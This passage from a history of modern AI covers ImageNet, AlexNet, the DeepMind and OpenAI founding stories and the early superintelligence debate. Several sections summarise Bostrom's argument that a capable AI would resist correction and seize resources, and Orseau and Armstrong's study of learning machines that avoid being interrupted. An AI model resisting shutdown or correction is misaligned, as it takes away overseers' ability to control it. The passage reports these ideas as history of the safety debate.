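The strongest case for CIFAR's funding is that it kept more young researchers in the field than would otherwise have stayed. The programme gave a scattered group regular contact and a way to attract students when other reviewers were discouraging them. CIFAR presents it as the start of the revival, with some justification. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to prepare deep networks one layer at a time, using unlabelled data, and "deep learning" became the field's new name. Members' laboratories also found that simpler units trained faster. But the network that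 won in 2012 did not use layer-by-layer preparation, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, who all had university posts and other grants, would probably have carried on without the programme. The programme had no part in creating the large collection of photographs or the chips that its members' methods turned out to need.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher then at Princeton University, thought her field was putting too much effort into algorithms and too little into data. Existing image collections covered a few dozen or a few hundred kinds of object. In 2007 she began building one meant to cover nearly everything with a name.

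Li's group took its categories from WordNet, a Princeton database of English words arranged by meaning, and collected candidate pictures from internet search engines. Students would have needed decades to check them all, so the group used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Workers saw a definition and a set of pictures, and marked those that contained the object. Several people checked each picture, and difficult categories, such as a particular breed of cat, required more checks. Nearly 50,000 workers in 167 countries took part. ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures when the group presented it in 2009, and eventually about 15 million in some 22,000 categories.

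Few people were interested at first. Li has said that she won none of the federal grants she applied for, and the project got only a poster at the main computer vision conference of 2009. The doubts were reasonable, since the methods then in use could barely handle a few hundred categories and nobody knew that more pictures would help. In 2010 she tried to attract users by starting an annual contest, described in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. The contest worked like DARPA's speech competitions, and its task used about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture and was marked wrong if none was right.

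### Graphics chips

To draw a scene in a video game, a chip has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of points many times a second. A layer of a neural network also consists of many multiplications and additions that don't depend on each other, so the same chip can do them at the same time.

Until the mid-2000s, a scientist who wanted to use a graphics chip had to write the calculation as instructions for drawing a picture. In 2006 Nvidia, a leading maker of these chips, announced CUDA, which let people write fairly ordinary programs for them. Nvidia put the necessary circuitry into all its new gaming cards, so gamers paid most of the cost, although most of them had no use for the circuitry. The company was making an expensive bet that scientists and engineers would find uses for programmable chips, but it was not betting on neural networks.

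### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, one of Hinton's doctoral students, had become very good at programming these cards. Ilya Sutskever, another student, was convinced that a large enough network would win Li's contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the resulting network, now known as AlexNet.

It was a larger version of LeCun's design, with five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The first layer had 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, the 3 being for red, green and blue. Altogether the network had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's best-known digit reader. Three choices made it possible to train:

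- The units output zero for a negative total and otherwise the total itself. The slope for a positive total is 1, so signals don't shrink as they pass back through the curve. In a smaller test, such units learned about six times as fast as a common smooth kind.
- The program trained on patches cut from different parts of each picture, and on their mirror images, so the network could not simply memorise the 1.2 million originals.
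- On every training picture, the program switched off a random half of the units in two of the large layers. This technique, dropout, stopped units from relying too much on particular partners.

Krizhevsky split the network across two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards because it did not fit into the 3 gigabytes of memory on one. The cards cost about $500 each at launch. He kept the machine in his bedroom at his parents' house, and Hinton joked, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*, that the group paid for the cards but Krizhevsky's parents paid for the electricity. Training took five to six days.

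| Entry | Five-guess error |
|---|---|
| Winner, 2010 | 28.2% |
| Winner, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Runner-up, 2012 | 26.2% |
| AlexNet, one network | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, average of five networks | 16.4% |
| AlexNet, average of seven networks (winner, 2012) | 15.3% |

AlexNet's error rate is usually given as 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This slightly overstates AlexNet's lead, because two of its seven networks had also trained on the rest of ImageNet. With training limited to the contest's own pictures, its error rate was 16.4%, still far below that of the runner-up, which also combined several methods. Other approaches had stopped improving, and most of the field switched to neural networks within about two years.

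More money would not have been enough. In the same summer, Google researchers including Ng and Jeff Dean trained a bigger network for three days on 16,000 processor cores, using mostly unlabelled video frames. Newspapers reported that it had learned to respond to cats. Its accuracy on ImageNet, however, was modest. The Toronto group had a tiny fraction of the equipment, but it used the right chips and labelled data.

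### Earlier networks on graphics chips

Several groups used graphics chips for neural networks before AlexNet. Researchers in South Korea had run a network on one by 2004, and a Microsoft group trained a convolutional network on one in 2006. In 2009 Ng's group at Stanford reported that graphics chips could speed up some kinds of training by up to 70 times.

Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues in Lugano, Switzerland, have the strongest claim to have anticipated AlexNet. In 2011 their deep convolutional networks, trained on Nvidia cards, won a contest for recognising German traffic signs, with about half the average error rate of the people tested. They also won contests on Chinese handwriting and medical images before the ImageNet result came out. Schmidhuber has complained for years that AlexNet gets credit for things his group did first. He is right about the combination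 of deep convolutional networks, backpropagation and graphics chips. Krizhevsky and his colleagues cited the Lugano work.

However, the Lugano contests used smaller pictures or fewer kinds of object than ImageNet, so many vision researchers could regard them as special cases. ImageNet was the test that their own methods had been failing. Two groups got this far within about 18 months of each other, and only one belonged to the CIFAR programme. So by 2011 somebody was likely to show that neural networks could win, as long as a few people had kept working on them and a hard enough public test existed.

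### The auction

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared, Kai Yu of the Chinese internet company Baidu wrote to Hinton, whom he had met at a workshop in Canada. Baidu soon offered $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years. Hinton asked whether he could seek other offers, and Baidu agreed. Hinton and his students then formed a company, DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans for any. They did this because companies pay far more to acquire a company than to hire new staff, ten times as much by Hinton's later estimate.

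The auction, as Metz describes it, took place in December 2012 during a conference at Lake Tahoe. Hinton ran it by email from room 731 of a casino hotel. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a small London company, and he did not tell any of them who else was bidding. Each new bid had to arrive within an hour of the last and exceed it by at least $1 million. DeepMind offered shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left, came back and left again at about $22 million. Close to midnight, with the price at $44 million, Hinton suspended the bidding and went to bed. The next day he told the two remaining bidders that the auction was over, and he sold to Google.

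Hinton said in a public conversation with Dean in 2025 that Google was always going to win. Jacobs, in *Geoffrey Hinton and Jeff Dean in Conversation*, mentions that Hinton had joined Google as a "64-year-old intern" under Dean. Hinton turned 65 in the week of the auction, so he already knew the company. A seller who only wanted the most money would hardly have stopped while two companies were still bidding, which supports Hinton's account, though people often revise their motives in hindsight. If Google was the intended winner, the other bids in practice raised the price it paid. Yu was still content, because the auction had shown Baidu's executives how much their rivals valued the technology.

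### From universities to companies

Companies were interested in neural networks before the auction, which gave a public example of how much a very small group of academics could be worth. LeCun had built his digit reader at a corporate lab, Bell Laboratories. From 2009, Hinton's students showed that neural networks could improve the part of a speech recogniser that identifies sounds, and Microsoft, IBM and Google took this up. Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry, turned down a free offer of the same technology, saying it wasn't interested in speech recognition.

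Bengio estimated in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still students. Microsoft's head of research compared their pay to that of first-year professional quarterbacks. Companies also attracted them with more data and computing power, both of which improved neural networks. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, recalled offering Hinton the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". He also said that Google had a copy of the web "sitting around" for anyone there who wanted it.

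Facebook set up its own group in September 2013 and recruited LeCun to lead it. Hinton worked at Google part-time, and both men kept their university posts, so neither left academia entirely. But the largest experiments now depended on company funding.

Bengio stayed in Montreal. He didn't think earning ten times more would make him happier, and he wanted to choose his own long-term problems. Companies had also begun to send him grants because they realised they would soon run out of people to hire. He planned to go from four graduate students to 15 that year.

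## DeepMind and the early superintelligence debate, 2000–2016

DeepMind, the small London company that soon dropped out of the auction for Hinton's group, had an unusual history for an AI developer. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had lectured on how superintelligent machines could catch humanity unprepared. The company met its first big investor through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was by then urging AI researchers to stop.

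### Joy's essay and its critics

In April 2000 Wired magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a small group might misuse them without the rare materials and government resources that a bomb takes, and because some of their products could copy themselves. He also expected computers to become more intelligent than people, and wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

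Joy co-chaired the US president's advisory committee on information technology, so people took notice. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, wrote that July that the essay was getting "a lot of buzz". Most prominent replies were hostile. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, quoted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, doubted that anyone could choose in advance which technologies to forgo when people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society. He added that faster chips need not be smarter. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called the developments inevitable and proposed ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, complained that technological prophets have "tunnel vision" and leave out how society changes a technology's course.

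Dertouzos was right about chips. But his point about foresight applies equally to promised benefits, so it gives no reason to expect a good result. The harder problem for Joy was that a scientist who gives up a line of research leaves it to others. No major funder withdrew from the fields he named, and the US government started a large nanotechnology programme the same year.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

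Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" was a popular name for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. At first, Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as soon as possible.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the change to late 2002. He had already accepted that an AI's designers needed to make it "friendly", meaning safe for humanity, but still assumed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong. He then concluded that his 1997 designs would have killed everyone if they had worked. He also decided that being more careful than competitors was no protection, because the problem might be too hard for even the best team. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know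 positively that the ground is safe." The institute turned from building AI to studying how to make it safe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's aim as lowering the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Legg disagreed in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving safety to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would lose the race and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be separated from the design of the AGI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, added that there was no point in building AGI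 sooner without knowing the plan would turn out well.

An example with invented numbers shows where they disagreed. If rival projects have a 40% chance of building a safe AGI, and a slow, careful team has a 5% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of building a safe one if it does, the overall chance of a safe outcome is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 42.5%. If hurrying raises the team's chance of finishing first to 30% but lowers its chance of building a safe AGI to 60%, the total rises to 46%, which supports Legg's view. But if the team's progress also alarms rivals, and they cut corners so that their chance of building a safe AGI drops to 30%, the total falls to 39%. Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, granted in the same thread that Legg's kind of reasoning could be valid, but warned that people apply it in a biased way.

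### How mainstream researchers responded

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, all established researchers. They included Andrew Ng but not Hinton, LeCun or Bengio. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

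The interim report of the *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel had reviewed earlier writing on both. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the report gives no argument that they were unlikely. The closest it comes is a remark that AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing, whereas the biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained a new ability to alter genes.

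The panel did take some risks seriously. It wanted research on how to check the full range of behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted "intelligence explosion" properly defined so that people could study how likely one was. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might use AI for malicious software that learned about its victims, although it knew of no such case. Newspaper readers got a different impression from the New York Times story on the meeting, which was headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" and is quoted in the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009).

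Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had also reacted as it did because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Yudkowsky's institute had also not made its case easy to assess. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that he had skimmed all of Yudkowsky's relevant writing and found no clear logical argument that AGI would almost certainly be disastrous unless its makers first proved it safe. Such arguments were easier to find after 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*.

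Selman reports that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years of the panel, mainly because computer vision had finally begun to work. Improved performance influenced them more than the arguments did. In 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

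### The founding of DeepMind

Legg had written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Lugano, where Schmidhuber's group worked. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he had proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

intelligence = sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the average reward the agent earns in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate that environment. An environment that takes ten bits to describe therefore counts twice as much as one that takes eleven. A perfect chess program scores badly because it earns rewards in only one environment. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, but the definition suggests a practical test of giving one learning program many different tasks and telling it only its score.

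On 31 October 2009 Legg explained this work to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the talk. Legg showed a program, MC-AIXI, that had taught itself noughts and crosses and a simple version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules. On his last slide, he predicted that in the early 2020s researchers would understand how the brain learns from reward, many groups would be building brain-like AGI, and some would get access to supercomputers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second. He also predicted that there would still be no practical theory of friendly AI.

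Such a supercomputer arrived in 2022, and the last prediction also held up. Brain research contributed much less than Legg expected, because the most capable systems by then had learned from text.

Legg met Demis Hassabis while doing postdoctoral research at University College London. Hassabis had been a child chess prodigy, co-written the hit video game *Theme Park* at 17, run a games company and then taken a doctorate in neuroscience. In 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family who had worked on social projects. Their aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) was unfashionable. Legg, who helped to popularise the term, recalls on the Google DeepMind podcast that people had considered talk of AGI the "lunatic fringe".

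That limited the choice of investors. Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Legg took Hassabis to the summit in 2010, according to *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, in the newsletter Millicosm, reports that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

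Hassabis won Thiel over by talking about chess rather than danger. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) recounts that he went to a party at Thiel's house and brought up the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth about the same but have different strengths. Thiel's firm invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI risk, invested later through his own fund and ended up with about 1% of the company.

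### Learning to play Atari

DeepMind's first famous result followed from Legg's idea of general intelligence. In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a network that learned seven 1970s and 1980s video games. It received the pixels, the score and a list of possible actions. Nobody told it what a ball or a spaceship was. It learned in five steps:

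1. The program turns each screen into a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four, so that the network can tell which way things are moving.
2. A convolutional network, of the kind that had won the ImageNet contest a year earlier, takes in the images and gives one number for every action. The number estimates how many points the player will collect from now on after taking that action, with later points counting for less.
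3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Sometimes it moves at random, always at the start of training and later one time in ten, so that it discovers things it would not have chosen.
4. It stores what happened: the images, the action, any points and the images that followed.
5. It picks 32 stored moments at random from a memory of up to a million, calculates a better estimate for each and uses backpropagation to move the network's output towards it.

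The better estimate in the last step comes from a rule called Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had published in 1989:

target = points just scored + discount × highest estimate for the next screen

Suppose the network's estimate for "move right" is 3.0, the program moves right and scores 1 point, and the best action on the next screen has an estimate of 2.4. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, so training raises the estimate for "move right" a little. Over many updates, value passes back from the scoring move to the moves that led up to it. The random picks matter because successive screens are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened.

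The network beat earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. In *Breakout*, which rewards quick reactions, it averaged 168 points to the expert's 31. In *Seaquest*, where a diver's submarine has to surface for air, it scored 1,705 to the expert's 28,010. It did poorly when points came only after a long plan, because random moves rarely earned them. Every part of the system already existed, and the games were old and simple, but one program learned all seven with almost the same settings, which earlier chess programs could not have done.

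### The sale to Google

DeepMind needed more and more computing power and had no product to pay for it. Thiel had liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he thought AI was too expensive and too mainstream and declined to invest more, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, on LessWrong. Hassabis also disliked spending time raising money.

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million. Facebook had offered more, but after talking with Mark Zuckerberg, Hassabis was convinced that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor, had also tried to buy the company. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute.

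The founders also got Google to promise that nobody would use their technology for weapons and that an outside board would oversee its safety and ethics. Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. The magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a legal agreement would give the board control over any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, three people selling a company with no revenue had won an unusual concession from one of the richest firms in the world, though it would not affect Google until an AGI existed.

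The board first met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. By the end of the year, both were backing a new competitor, OpenAI. According to Mallaby, Hassabis believed they had used what they heard to double-cross him. Whether or not they had planned this, the board could hardly oversee DeepMind while its members were financing a rival. Google never published the board's membership or any of its decisions.

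### AlphaGo

Lighthill had argued in 1973 that the combinatorial explosion would defeat general search methods, and the board game Go seemed to support his argument. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, so there are nearly 4 billion ways to play the next four moves. Nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions like those in chess programs, since all the stones in Go are alike.

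In January 2016, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo in the journal Nature. The program looked ahead through possible moves, as chess programs do, but learned which moves to consider and how to evaluate positions. The team trained a "policy network" on 30 million positions from strong amateur and professional games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, and the team used those games to train a "value network" to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

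During a match the program built a tree of possible continuations, adding to it thousands of times before each move. At every branch it followed the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

score = average result so far + policy probability / (1 + number of visits)

Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B only 0.1. After five visits A has an average result of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6/6 = 0.60. After one visit B has a result of 0.58, so its score is 0.58 + 0.1/2 = 0.63, and the program explores B next. Early in a search, the program mostly explored moves to which the policy network gave high probabilities, but it shifted to other moves if their results were better. When it reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast game played out to the end, and used that average to update every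 move on the path. When the search ended, it played the move it had visited most.

The policy network let the program skip most of the 250 moves, and the value network let it stop searching before the end of the game. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation, and won 4–1. In the second game it made a move that professionals at first took for a mistake. Its policy network had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000. Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move, and AlphaGo then played badly for some time before its estimates showed that it was losing.

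South Korea responded two days after the match by announcing a five-year AI fund of 1 trillion won, about $860 million. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and two professors who had advised the government compared AlphaGo's effect in Beijing to Sputnik's in Washington. China had already been preparing AI policies, so the match probably affected their urgency and size more than their existence. The match's effect on private investment is harder to isolate, because companies had been bidding for neural network researchers since 2012. Speaking at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis suggested that AlphaGo may have been the start of the modern AI era. That is generous, because AlphaGo contributed little to the first large language models, though training on outcomes that a program can check later became important again.

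### Did concern about safety shape the company?

After the board's failure, DeepMind's founders spent years trying to get partial independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had proposed, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofit organisations, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it had lost £477 million in 2019 alone. In 2025, Google deleted a pledge not to build weapons from its published AI principles.

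This long effort is the best evidence that the founders meant what they said about safety. After the sale DeepMind had all the money it could use, and quarrelling with its owner brought no commercial advantage, though talk of danger may help to attract recruits and donors. Legg had also been making the same arguments since before DeepMind existed. Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for over thirty hours, is a sympathetic source, but his publisher, Penguin Random House, points out that he also drew on rivals and on Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis.

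The concern had much less influence on the research. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could have built the Atari system and AlphaGo in the same way. DeepMind did a small amount of early safety work alongside them. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford studied Wiener's old problem of the off switch in machines that learn. If people often interrupt such a machine, it may learn to avoid interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, the rule behind the Atari player, does not have this fault under certain conditions, although Watkins had not designed it with that in mind. Its target depends on the best next action, not on the one that somebody forced it to take.

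In 2010, the people worried about superintelligence were nearly the only ones who took AGI seriously enough to fund it, or to introduce its builders to someone who would. Hassabis would probably have started an AI company without their help, but perhaps later and with a less ambitious aim. Mallaby describes him as never part of the Singularity crowd, but he shared its assumption that AGI would be safest if a single team built it, and he imagined gathering the best scientists in one secluded place. That plan depended on everyone else agreeing not to build AGI separately, and DeepMind's success gave Musk a reason to do so.

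## The founding of OpenAI and its turn to profit

Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, to build artificial general intelligence first. Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests in very young companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but by the summer of 2019 it had a for-profit arm and Microsoft had promised it $1 billion. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on LessWrong, arranges the founders' messages from these years by date.

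### Superintelligence and the Puerto Rico letter

Both men had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would take control, and Bostrom tried to explain how they might. He argued that intelligence doesn't come with any particular goal, so a very capable machine might pursue nothing but making paperclips. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the machine stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has plenty of energy and computers. A superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal would therefore tend to resist correction and take resources that people need. If machines also improved very quickly, the first successful project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and a great deal would depend on who ran it and how careful they were.

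Bostrom assumed a machine that plans towards only one goal, and his argument is most worrying if progress is sudden. Nobody could test either condition in 2014, but the argument persuaded some influential readers. Musk wrote on Twitter that August that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and the following February Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

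In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter released afterwards called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial as well as more capable. DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Yann LeCun and Eric Horvitz, whose panel had been very sceptical in 2009. The letter was easy to sign because it did not call for slowing down. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for safety research, and in July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, roughly one-ninetieth of what Google had paid for DeepMind.

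Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People would see a crowded Mars coming for decades and could deal with it then. The comparison suits AI if dangerous systems arrive as gradually, but Bostrom disputed that they would. It also leaves out that several companies, including Baidu, were spending heavily to develop advanced AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later replied that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

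### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His short email contains an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody can stop it. Altman's answer was "almost definitely not".
2. If somebody is going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.
3. A new project could compete, because it could recruit many of the 50 or so best people.
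4. A nonprofit could make the technology "belong to the world" while paying its staff as a startup would.

Even if the first premise is true, people might still be able to delay AI, and a few more years could matter a great deal to safety research. Altman gave no reason for the second premise. Musk feared that DeepMind would rule the world, and he has said that Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "speciesist" for putting people before machines. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that a well-funded rival would not make Google hurry. Shane Legg had made a similar argument to Altman's in 2008, saying that a group too slow to compete would have little influence.

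The fourth premise soon ran into difficulty. In June Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, only five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

By November the plan was for a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk said the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. The others kept the nonprofit plan, but his suggestion became important in court ten years later.

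OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and now worked at Google, agreed to join only that day. His co-founder Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, so OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's stated purpose therefore helped it greatly in recruiting, since people accepted much lower pay to work there.

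### How open OpenAI meant to be

Three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court record emailed Musk to warn that giving AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised the essay's argument for the other founders: if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and an AI improves itself very rapidly once it reaches a certain level, then publishing everything helps unscrupulous people who have the most hardware.

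Sutskever largely accepted this. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "Open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had accused it of secrecy in his first lawsuit.

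Brockman was fairly frank about this in public. In March 2016 he drafted an answer for Wired magazine saying OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. He also argued that many AI systems of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. That is true only if defending against a dangerous system is about as easy as attacking with one, and Brockman gave no reason to think it is.

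### What happened to the billion dollars

Musk chose the figure of $1 billion for the funding commitment in OpenAI's launch announcement. He told Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and wrote, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI said in the announcement that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

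OpenAI's donors gave roughly $130 million, about an eighth of the announced sum. In February 2016 Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to an index of trial exhibits by Tech Emails. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk, which is consistent with that figure, and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk's own first complaint, however, had claimed that he gave more than $44 million.

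Discounted computing made up part of the difference. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of cloud computing over three years for $10 million. OpenAI would also try out Microsoft's software and "evangelize" for it among developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him nauseous. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotional duties and offered $50 million of computing under an agreement that either side could end at any time. Musk agreed on condition that Microsoft didn't use the deal in its advertising.

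### From ideas to computers

In February 2016 the founders still expected to succeed through talent. Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people. He said that large computer clusters were worth having but that they "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell.

By June 2017 Sutskever was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. A technical change explains much of this shift in his view. Previously, a company with a thousand chips could run many experiments at once but could hardly speed up any single one, so a university with a few graphics cards could train a network about as large as Google's. Engineers then learned to split one experiment across hundreds of chips. Each chip calculates how to adjust the parameters to reduce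 the network's error on its own share of the training examples, the chips average their results, and all of them make the same change. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a competitive laboratory needed had become 10 to 100 times larger.

In July he went further and wrote that all past failures in AI might have been due to slow computers. He wanted to increase OpenAI's 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and guessed that Google's main AI group had about 100,000. He thought less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough for AGI. Within three years, he expected AI to prove a long-standing open theorem and to win programming competitions consistently. AI did not do either until the mid-2020s, using far more hardware.

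OpenAI's own evidence came from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight for control of a map. The researchers began with a one-against-one version. Their program learned by playing copies of itself, so it always had an opponent of about its own strength and could play as many games as computing time allowed.

The rule OpenAI developed for this kind of learning, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the program can change at once. The network gives every possible action a probability. After an action, the program compares the result with its prediction. If the result was better than predicted, training makes that action more likely, but normally stops rewarding the change once the probability has risen by about 20%, for example from 0.10 to 0.12. The program then has to play more games and measure again before the next change. This limit prevents a few lucky games from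 ruining the program's play. Thousands of processors can play the next batch of games at the same time.

Brockman testified in 2026 that Jakub Pachocki trained the first version on 16 processor cores and that the team then doubled the number every week. Lawler and Lopatto (2026) quote him as saying that the program also got twice as good each time and that "there was no limit." Nobody can measure exactly whether a program has become twice as good at such a game, and Brockman was a defendant recalling events of nine years earlier. However, Sutskever had reported in June 2017 that experiments were using more than 1,000 cores, which takes six doublings from 16, and that adding more still improved performance.

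On 11 August 2017 the program beat a top professional, Danylo Ishutin, in front of a large audience in Seattle. OpenAI's team of five programs first beat the world champions in April 2019, though some accounts of the trial wrongly say the 2017 program did so in Seattle.

### When the founders turned to profit

Several founders told the court that the Dota win started the discussion about a for-profit company. Sutskever told the jury the reasoning was that progress in AI requires a big computer, because the brain is one. The website of the radio station AM 870 The Answer carried his testimony. According to Miller (2026), Brockman said that Musk supported a conversion, especially after the win.

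The messages show that the discussion began before the match. On 13 July Brockman reported that Musk had called the nonprofit right for the early days but perhaps not for now, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, after a news story about China's AI plan, Brockman proposed a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, followed at some point by a government project. On the night of the win, Musk wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

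Nobody had yet shown that larger computers would help as much with language or science as with games, where a program can generate its own examples by playing. The founders were extrapolating from one game and a few results at other companies, but they believed that waiting for proof would leave them further behind Google.

### The fight over control

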